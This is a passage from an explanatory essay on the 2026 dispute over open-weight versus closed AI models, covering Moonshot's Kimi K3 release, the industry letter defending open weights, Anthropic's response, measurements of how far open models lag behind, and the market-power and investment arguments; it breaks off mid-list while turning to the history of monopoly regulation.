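# Open-weight and regulated AI: the arguments over who should control powerful models

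## What open-weight models are and how the 2026 dispute began

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, has billions or trillions of weights, which determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers without asking permission. Most of the strongest models are closed, which means their developers keep the weights private and sell access only through their own service or a licensed host.

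People disagree about which arrangement suits powerful models and how much governments should supervise either one. Supporters of open weights fear that a few companies will decide who may use AI and at what price. Others fear that a developer will release a dangerous capability that nobody can take back. Many of them want governments to test, license or even own frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. In July 2026 a Chinese company's release turned this long-running argument into a fight over American policy. Most large US technology companies signed a public letter defending open weights, but Anthropic, a leading developer, did not.

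### What a user gets

Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the 2026 dispute, is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It fits on an ordinary hard drive but is harder to run. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. So most people who use a model this large rent it from a hosting company. Willison found seven such companies already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Small open models can run on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use one, without needing a signal, to diagnose diseased cassava leaves.

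Holding the weights also lets a user change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training that alters how the model behaves. Downstream developers, who adapt released models or build products on them, depend on this freedom. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that the coding start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2.

The same freedom lets users run a model without its safeguards, the measures a developer takes against misuse. Some of these, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers and do not come with the download. Trained refusals are in the weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes as relatively easy.

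Downloading a model's weights doesn't give users most of what went into making them. James Landay, who directs Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, complains in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that users can't see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". Open-source AI meets a stricter standard because the developer also releases enough of the code and data information for others to study and rebuild the system. Researchers can then examine how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, for example, or audit how fairly it represents different populations, rather than guess from observing the finished system.

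Very few releases meet the stricter standard. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the best-known definition, asks for. Exceptions outside that group include a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Kimi K3 also falls short on its licence. A business that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it may use K3 commercially. Willison credits the company with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

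### Four powers

Control over a model can be divided into the powers to run it, change it, monitor its use and withdraw it. Publishing the weights changes who holds each power.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run it | The developer and any host it licenses | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware |
| Change it | The developer | Anyone with a copy and the means to fine-tune it |
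| Monitor its use | The developer and its licensed hosts | Whoever runs a given copy, for that copy only |
| Withdraw it | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Nobody, once copies have spread |

Two episodes in 2026 show how much control the developer of a closed model has over its use. In June, Anthropic quietly downgraded certain requests to its most capable model and changed course only after criticism, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. A company can do this only if it sees incoming requests and can change how they are handled, so it could not have done the same to a customer running a private copy of the weights. Stanford HAI recounts how the US Commerce Department, with a single export-control order, forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, which cut off every customer.

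No such order could work on a model whose weights are already public, so publishing weights can't be undone. A developer can keep a model closed and publish its weights later, but once it has published them, deleting its own copy and shutting down its service won't stop the copies on other people's machines from working. If it discovers a dangerous flaw and releases a corrected version, the flawed one remains available to anyone who prefers it. A licence gives the developer some hold over a large hosting company, which it can identify and sue, but very little over an anonymous user.

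Neither side of the 2026 dispute denies this. The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The two sides disagree about what follows. A mistaken release is permanent, which is a reason for care beforehand. But irreversibility is also a large part of what users want from open weights, since a hospital or start-up that builds on a downloaded model knows that no supplier or foreign government can switch it off.

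A model can be both open and regulated, because openness depends on who holds the weights and regulation on what the law requires of the people who make, sell or use the model. An open model can also go through official tests before its weights are released. Two government bodies that test models, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 while it was available only through Moonshot's service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, four days before the weights came out, rated its hacking ability well below that of the leading models. The test was not a condition of the release, which Moonshot had already scheduled. A country could make such tests a condition of release, at least within its own market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese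 AI Models* proposes that every model, including open-weight ones, should have to pass safety tests to gain market access.

A closed model can also escape regulation. Keeping the weights private lets the developer monitor and withdraw the model, but doesn't oblige it to use that power for anyone else's benefit. In the case of the downgraded requests, the pressure Quiroz-Gutierrez describes came from critics, not a regulator. The framework for AI developers that the White House adopted in August 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

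### Who publishes weights, and how far behind they are

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The main ones are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). Mistral, a French company, also publishes open-weight models, as do Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines in the United States, which publish some of their models. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for software work and office tasks. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That figure overstates their share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's data leaves out customers who go straight to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

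People usually compare open and closed models by asking how long ago a closed model first matched the open model's ability. Raschka (2026) made this comparison as of December 3, 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He took an open-weight model's score on a general capability scale and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days since then.

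The leading open-weight model on that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months (177 days) behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

The lag depends on the date of measurement. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it then grew by one day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Lags at release are therefore the fairer way to compare models from different years, and they show no clear trend. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

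All of this needs a scale that means the same thing in 2024 and in 2026, which is hard to get. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to judge all past models on a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its era.

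Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index uses item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Given enough results, a statistician can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. This places two models on one scale even if they were never given the same test, provided that a chain of other models and tests connects them.

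Other measures of the lag give different results. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in the lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, the same day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin didn't believe this projection. Across 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months, and that much of the apparent catching-up came from coding. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the lag in hacking skills is six to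 seven months.

A single number also obscures how much the models' performance varies by task. In the results that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 78% of tasks on a software engineering benchmark, while two current closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each solved 71%. On a benchmark of scientific work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 36% and GPT-6 Astra scored 68%.

Three to five months seems a reasonable estimate of the general lag between closed models and the best open-weight model, with longer lags for particular skills and for models from outside China. This lag is the preparation time, when governments and companies can get ready for everyone to have a capability that so far exists only in closed models. Raschka cautions that he could date closed models only by their public release, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open-weight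 developers may have done so too.

### July 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. Moonshot said the model still trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but the gap was small enough to cause alarm. In blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Fortune reported that K3 also cost less, at $15 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), against $50 for Fable.

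Within days, reports appeared that US officials were considering a ban. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), dated July 20, quoted unnamed sources who said that parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese models in 2025. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off unlicensed American access. The White House had considered an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of them had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea.

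According to The Decoder's summary of *New York Times* reporting, the US administration's options in 2026 included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

These plans targeted Chinese models, most of which happen to be open-weight. The CFR interviewee said nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as a category. But it was easy to confuse a ban on Chinese models with a ban on open-weight models, partly because the first would have removed most of the strong open-weight models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote on July 19 that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

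In the week of July 20, the administration defended open models but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, objected to covert distillation on an industrial scale. He considered it legitimate for developers to distil large models into small, cheap ones, which they do routinely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for firms whose copying amounted to theft.

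The industry letter came out on Friday, July 24. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) noted that it mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had signed by July 28. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

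The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect this to increase competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and to let customers keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine an open model and help repair it.

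They asked policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying through distillation, without restricting ordinary uses of the technique.

Moonshot published the weights of K3 on Monday, July 27, as promised. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered his critics in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about the dangers that worried him.

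Amodei named two such dangers. The greater one, in his view, is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or for deep repression at home. This danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret. The lesser danger is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights may add to this second danger, because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks, so a ban on business use would not stop the likely attackers.

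He made three proposals in place of a ban:

- The United States should sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which in his account lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, with exemptions for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He added that such testing would have to be global to be effective, with China's agreement.

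Amodei said that he agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the matter.

Neither side asked for a ban on open weights, and both wanted targeted action against unlawful distillation. The signatories did not take up chip exports. The two sides differed most on testing. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants a compulsory test before anyone has been harmed. The two approaches might have similar results for a closed model, because its developer can withdraw it if harm appears. With open weights, a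 test can keep a dangerous model out of circulation only if it comes before publication, and many of the signatories would call it premature to make developers wait for the result.

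## Market power and open weights

The industry letter of July 2026 defends open weights largely on grounds of competition. Its signatories want each organisation to match the model to the job and, as Microsoft and the others put it, to reserve frontier-scale capability for "genuine frontier problems". Behind this lies an argument about market power, which is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals:

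1. Only a few firms can train frontier models.
2. A firm that keeps its weights closed decides what customers pay and what they may do with the model.
3. Weights that anyone can download give those customers somewhere else to go.
4. So open weights limit the power of the firms at the frontier.

Open models could restrain closed developers' prices even if few customers switch. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, borrows from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist tends to behave competitively when its customers have a cheap and credible alternative. He admits the fit is loose, since the theory assumes that a new competitor risks almost no money it can't get back, and training a frontier model risks a great deal. He also compares open models to generic drugs. When a generic arrives, the original maker cuts its price towards the generic's and seeks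 profit from newer treatments. If AI works the same way, closed developers should have to lower the price of any ability that an open model has matched, while the newest abilities stay expensive.

### How few firms, and how much power they have

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that frontier training runs on clusters of accelerators that only a handful of firms and states can get. But that handful is larger than the two companies people usually name. *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (Lambert, 2026) ranked eight developers by their best model in July, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Moonshot third. Chinese laboratories have raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones. Lambert thinks they can keep up partly because they concentrate on catching up, which costs less than developing new methods first. The first premise is therefore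 true of leading but much less true of following a few months behind. This helps the competition argument, because the third premise needs a close follower that publishes its weights.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides evidence for the second premise from prices and usage on the OpenRouter marketplace between May and September 2025. Customers could get OpenAI's GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, from Anthropic, Amazon and Google, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, had 16 competing hosts.

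*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a closed developer, as well as setting the price, decides what information its customers get and how they can adapt the model. Some customers also worry that their supplier will become a rival. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), an executive at the software company SmartBear said that one attraction of open weights was avoiding the risk that an AI laboratory would build a competing product.

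Still, closed developers can't set prices entirely as they like. According to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, Anthropic told investors that its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $16.8 billion. About a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year came from two customers, who can presumably bargain. Closed developers also undercut each other. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta released its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 below its rivals' prices, and that Mark Zuckerberg said other laboratories' pricing had "very high margins". Some of the price restraint credited to open weights may therefore come from rivalry among closed developers.

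### What customers paid and used

In the summer of 2025, most customers were staying with closed models. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost $0.23 per million tokens on average, against $1.86 for closed ones, and reached about 90% of the closed models' score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took 96% of the revenue. After allowing for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that an open model was used 63% to 88% less than a comparable closed one. For example, Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 was used far more.

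To put a value on this, they simulated moving all of each closed model's usage, week by week, to an open model that scored higher and cost less, wherever one existed. Spending fell by about 70%. They then assumed that the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, behaves like OpenRouter, which handles about 1% of it or less. On that assumption, customers could have saved $24.8 billion.

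The headline number is shaky, as Nagle and Yue largely acknowledge. It leaves out the value of anything besides price and benchmark performance, such as reliability or having an established company to sue. They list other possible reasons for staying with a closed model, including having to rewrite prompts tuned to that model, and misunderstanding. Some organisations told them they feared that foreign operatives could intercept queries to a foreign-trained model even when the organisation ran it on its own machines.

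A second simulation in the same paper matters more for the competition argument. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models had not existed and their users had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more across the market, or 1% to 3.5% of spending. Many open models had a cheap closed substitute, such as Google's smallest Gemini models. So the direct saving from open weights in 2025 was small, though the estimate leaves out any effect open models had on closed models' prices.

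Usage changed quickly in 2026. Vercel, which routes requests from software products to AI models, publishes monthly figures in reports such as *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives Vercel's figures for December and August, and Tunguz, a venture investor, gives a later snapshot of OpenRouter.

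| Period | Platform | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% |
| December 2025 | Vercel | 7% | not given |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter | 69% | not given |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | almost 9% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | not given |

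Both platforms exist to make switching easy, so they overstate how readily the average company switches. In June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In August, PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp that he saw experiments among clients but nothing at scale.

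Some large companies have shifted part of their AI work to open-weight models, however. In January, the dating service Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It now sends some of its users' requests to open-weight models. The telecoms company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models, with a target of 70% within a year. Both cases come from the *Financial Times*, as relayed by the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* also describes AT&T increasing its use of open models, but puts the share at 25% now and 80% eventually.

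Customers also change models often. Tunguz (2025) reported that most models on OpenRouter lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which also used data from Microsoft's cloud, found frequent turnover among the leading models. Much of this turnover is probably people trying new releases, and some is movement between closed models. But it suggests that the inertia of 2025 came less from technical lock-in than from habit and caution.

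It is harder to show that all this has forced closed developers to charge less. Several commentators say it has or will. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, writes that open weights cap prices even if most users never run a model themselves. According to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, speakers at a September conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with limiting customers' costs. But Nagle and Yue found that prices within a model family barely changed during the summer of 2025, contrary to what the comparison with generic drugs predicts.

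Vercel's figures also complicate the argument. The average price per token on its platform rose by almost 20% in May 2026 and stayed flat in June, while cheap open-weight models grew from 11% to 29% of tokens. The average price of a closed-model token must therefore have risen by roughly half between April and June, probably because easy work moved to open models and hard work stayed with the most expensive closed ones. This fits a narrower conclusion, that open weights limit what a developer can charge for work an open model does well but have little effect on the price of the newest abilities.

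### A worked example

Suppose a company's product generates 1 billion output tokens a month. At July 2026 prices, Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, and Kimi K3 costs $15 from a hosting company. The other numbers below are assumptions, and the calculation excludes the smaller charge for input tokens.

Fable costs the company $50,000 a month. K3 would cost $15,000 for the same number of tokens, but it may need more. Dean Ball, who runs strategic futures at OpenAI and formerly advised the White House on AI, found K3 "very token hungry" in his limited use. If it needs twice as many tokens, the bill rises to $30,000. Engineers would also have to rewrite and test prompts. If that work costs $120,000, it adds $10,000 a month over a year. The company would then spend $40,000 a month with K3, saving $10,000 a month.

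More generally, the customer stays with the closed model as long as its price *P* per million tokens satisfies

*P* ≤ *rp* + *S*/(*TQ*) + *v*

*p* is the open model's price, *r* is the number of tokens it needs for each token the closed model needs, *S* is the one-off cost of switching, *T* is the number of months over which the customer spreads that cost, *Q* is the customer's monthly use of the closed model in millions of tokens, and *v* is what the closed model's better answers are worth to the customer per million tokens. In the example, the first two terms come to 2 × 15 + 120,000/(12 × 1,000) = 40. Fable at $50 therefore keeps this customer only if its better answers are worth at least $10 per million tokens. They easily could be worth that much for a hard programming task, but probably not for sorting customer complaints.

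How much a buyer saves by using an open model depends on which one they choose. Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July, assuming nine input tokens for every output token, and found that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper.

The company could also run K3 itself. The weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes, which fills 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot recommends at least 64, because the model needs more memory for every conversation it is handling and more chips to answer quickly. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 64 of them cost about $138,000 a month, compared with the $30,000 the company would pay a host. Renting the chips becomes cheaper only above about 9.2 billion output tokens a month, or some 3,600 every second, assuming the cluster can produce that many.

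A company of AT&T's size might reach such volumes. For nearly everyone else, leaving a closed developer means going to a host, which can keep its chips busy with many customers' requests. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that running a model costs money each time somebody uses it, even if the weights are free.

How much customers gain depends on how hard the hosts compete, and the licence affects that competition. Any company could host DeepSeek-V3, but large hosts of K3 need Moonshot's agreement, and most of those that Willison found were charging Moonshot's own price. A restrictive licence lets the publisher of an open-weight model keep some of the pricing power that a closed developer has.

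### Chips, clouds and marketplaces

Customers who can leave a closed model may still depend on the same few companies for everything else. Widder, Whittaker and West made this objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They examined the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that make up an AI system. They argued that openness lets people inspect, reuse and build on a model, but does not by itself change the concentration of power in the industry, because a few large companies still control the scarce resources. They added that such companies have long benefited from open-source software, and use talk of openness in ways that can strengthen their position.

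*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that hosting models falls to a few companies, and that researchers can find some funding to train models but very little to run them. As a result, open weights often "remain inert for most users". Developers also tend not to release the later training, tools and prompts that make a model useful.

Later events have supported the objection. Fireworks, a hosting company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion. In September Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, paid almost $13 billion for Hugging Face, the platform from which most people download open models.

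This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks open weights will spread power through the whole AI industry, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that they limit the power of model developers. Hosts that all offer the same file can compete only on price, speed and service, so none of them can easily charge what a sole supplier would. But customers may not get all of the saving. If chips are scarce, cheaper models could let the chip maker charge more, and publishing weights doesn't prevent that. Governments have older remedies for a company that controls something everyone else needs, and those apply to chips and clouds at least as naturally as to models.

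### Why companies give weights away

The third premise also depends on someone continuing to publish open weights. Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university or volunteers. The companies that publish their weights spend large sums on training and then let others have the result, for different reasons.

Nvidia's reason is the simplest. Models and chips are complements, so when models get cheaper, people use more of them and need more chips. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls giving away one product to sell more of another "commoditizing a complement". Nvidia probably also prefers selling to thousands of hosts and businesses rather than to a few giant customers, because giant customers can afford to design their own chips. Microsoft announced its latest, the Maia 300, in October 2026.

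Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can pay for models without selling them. A free model costs Meta few sales and may take many from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Meta has changed its policy twice in a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, though its earlier models had been open-weight. Alderson, writing before Meta reversed course, saw a general retreat from open weights. Alibaba was releasing some models first, or only, through its own service, and Moonshot and Mistral had attached conditions to their licences.

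In August Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, which Fortune read as a criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the change to the market, where the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control of their models. In October Meta released its best model, Muse Wonder, as a closed one, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers. Patience points out that neither release earns Meta anything directly.

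Chinese laboratories first published their models' weights for practical reasons. Lambert, who has visited several of them, says that they needed adoption, attention and feedback, above all from developers around San Francisco. Ball adds that they know few people would pay for a Chinese model that trails the frontier. They also lack the chips to serve many customers, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions after it released K3. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that this could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's infrastructure. Open-weight companies can still earn money from hosting, adapting models for particular customers and selling agents, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), though investors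 have given them far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Government policy also supports publishing, and in July Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source.

None of these motives is permanent. A laboratory that publishes because it is behind has less reason to do so once it catches up, and one that publishes because it lacks chips may stop when it can buy more. If laboratories stopped publishing, customers could keep using the last open model, but closed models would move ahead and *v* in the formula above would rise month by month. For now, the supply of new open models is growing. Besides Meta's return, Alibaba announced in July that it would publish a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, although it had usually kept its largest models closed. With several publishers in two countries, any one publisher's decision matters less than it did when Meta's Llama led the field.

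### Ball's argument about investment

Ball agreed that open weights reduce frontier developers' power over prices, and objected to them for that reason. Of the objections to open weights, his caused the most argument in 2026. He made it on July 17, the day after Moonshot announced K3, in a post that onusoz (2026) reposted with a hostile comment. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning investment in data centres and chips. He thought that if open models came to dominate, one probable outcome was "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a kind of public infrastructure.

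Ball argued in an earlier essay, which Willison quoted in June, that a developer has only a few months after releasing a model to earn back what it spent, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. For example, a model that cost $6 billion to train and earned $2 billion a month until an open model matched it would make a $2 billion profit if that took four months, but lose $2 billion if it took two. After such a loss, investors may not pay for the developer's next model. Ball argues that as private money leaves, only the state can fund frontier models. He says that while he was in government, people who favoured fast AI progress lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

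Lambert accepts the first half of this argument, that strong open models leave closed laboratories with less profit to reinvest and lower valuations. He expects both effects to slow the arrival of the most powerful AI. He thinks this is good for society, because lower prices spread AI through the economy, power over it is less concentrated in a few laboratories, and everyone gets more time to deal with new capabilities. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether slower progress at the frontier is a drawback.

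Stout, writing for the website Truth on the Market, rejects both parts of this argument. He says a cheap, interchangeable product is a commodity, and markets supply commodities all the time. He adds that public goods, which economists define as things that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, don't have to come from the state. Private companies and individuals supply open-source software, for example. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows does, and the profit moved to other products that use it, including Google's Android and much of the cloud business.

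He also argues that Ball can't hold both that frontier abilities are valuable and that open weights will end the investment they need. If customers keep paying for those abilities, free substitutes pose little threat. If they switch, they have decided that the frontier isn't worth the extra money, which is ordinary competition.

A new model can be very valuable to its users while its developer captures only a small part of that value, because rivals match it within months. Economists have the same worry about inventions that are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and this is the usual argument for patents. Linux is an imperfect comparison for frontier models because many contributors built it gradually, whereas someone has to pay for a frontier training run in advance.

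So Ball's mechanism is sound in principle, but its importance depends on its size. The evidence is divided on how fast the window is closing. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each of three eras since 2022, open models took half as long as in the era before to match the first closed model of the new kind, while Raschka's lags at release show no clear trend. Investors have not been deterred so far. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the open-weight share on Vercel was climbing past half, and some investors valued the company at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Revenue growth had been about 147% in the quarter before, but Patience doubts that the slowdown is a crisis. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, is less confident. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, he finds it hard to justify the closed laboratories'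 valuations solely by how well their apps and services retain users.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) tries to infer investors' beliefs from market prices. It finds that US government bond yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed model release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Investors seem to respond differently to the two, but many other things affect bond yields, so the finding is weak evidence about whether anyone will build fewer data centres.

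The claim that less investment would lead to state provision is much weaker. It leaves out the companies that have their own reasons to pay for open models. It also leaves out the effect on which developers survive. If open weights make selling models unprofitable, the developers most at risk are those that depend on that income, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that can fund training from advertising, chips or cloud services would survive, and most of them were already giants before they built any models. That possibility should trouble supporters of the competition argument.

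Stout allows that Chinese open weights are easier to object to as a trade practice. A country that sells below cost to ruin another's industry is dumping, and trade law has remedies for it. He doubts that the charge would succeed, because a firm that sells at a loss to drive out competitors normally needs to raise its prices later, and he can't see how a laboratory that gives its models away could do that. But the laboratory could stop releasing weights and charge for its next model. Lambert says that Chinese policy in other industries, such as cars and solar panels, has been to win distribution first and take profits later. Free copies of the old model would limit what the laboratory could charge for the new one, though less as the old model became outdated.

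## What the regulation of monopolies shows

American governments have dealt before with companies that controlled something other businesses needed. They broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984, opened AT&T's patents in 1956, and fought Microsoft in court from 1998 to 2001. People who want to regulate AI developers draw on this history, and supporters of open weights can draw on it too:

1. A company that controls something its rivals or customers need can overcharge them or shut them out.
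2. When governments forced such companies to split up or share, new firms entered and innovation rose.
3. A few companies now control the frontier models on which other businesses build.
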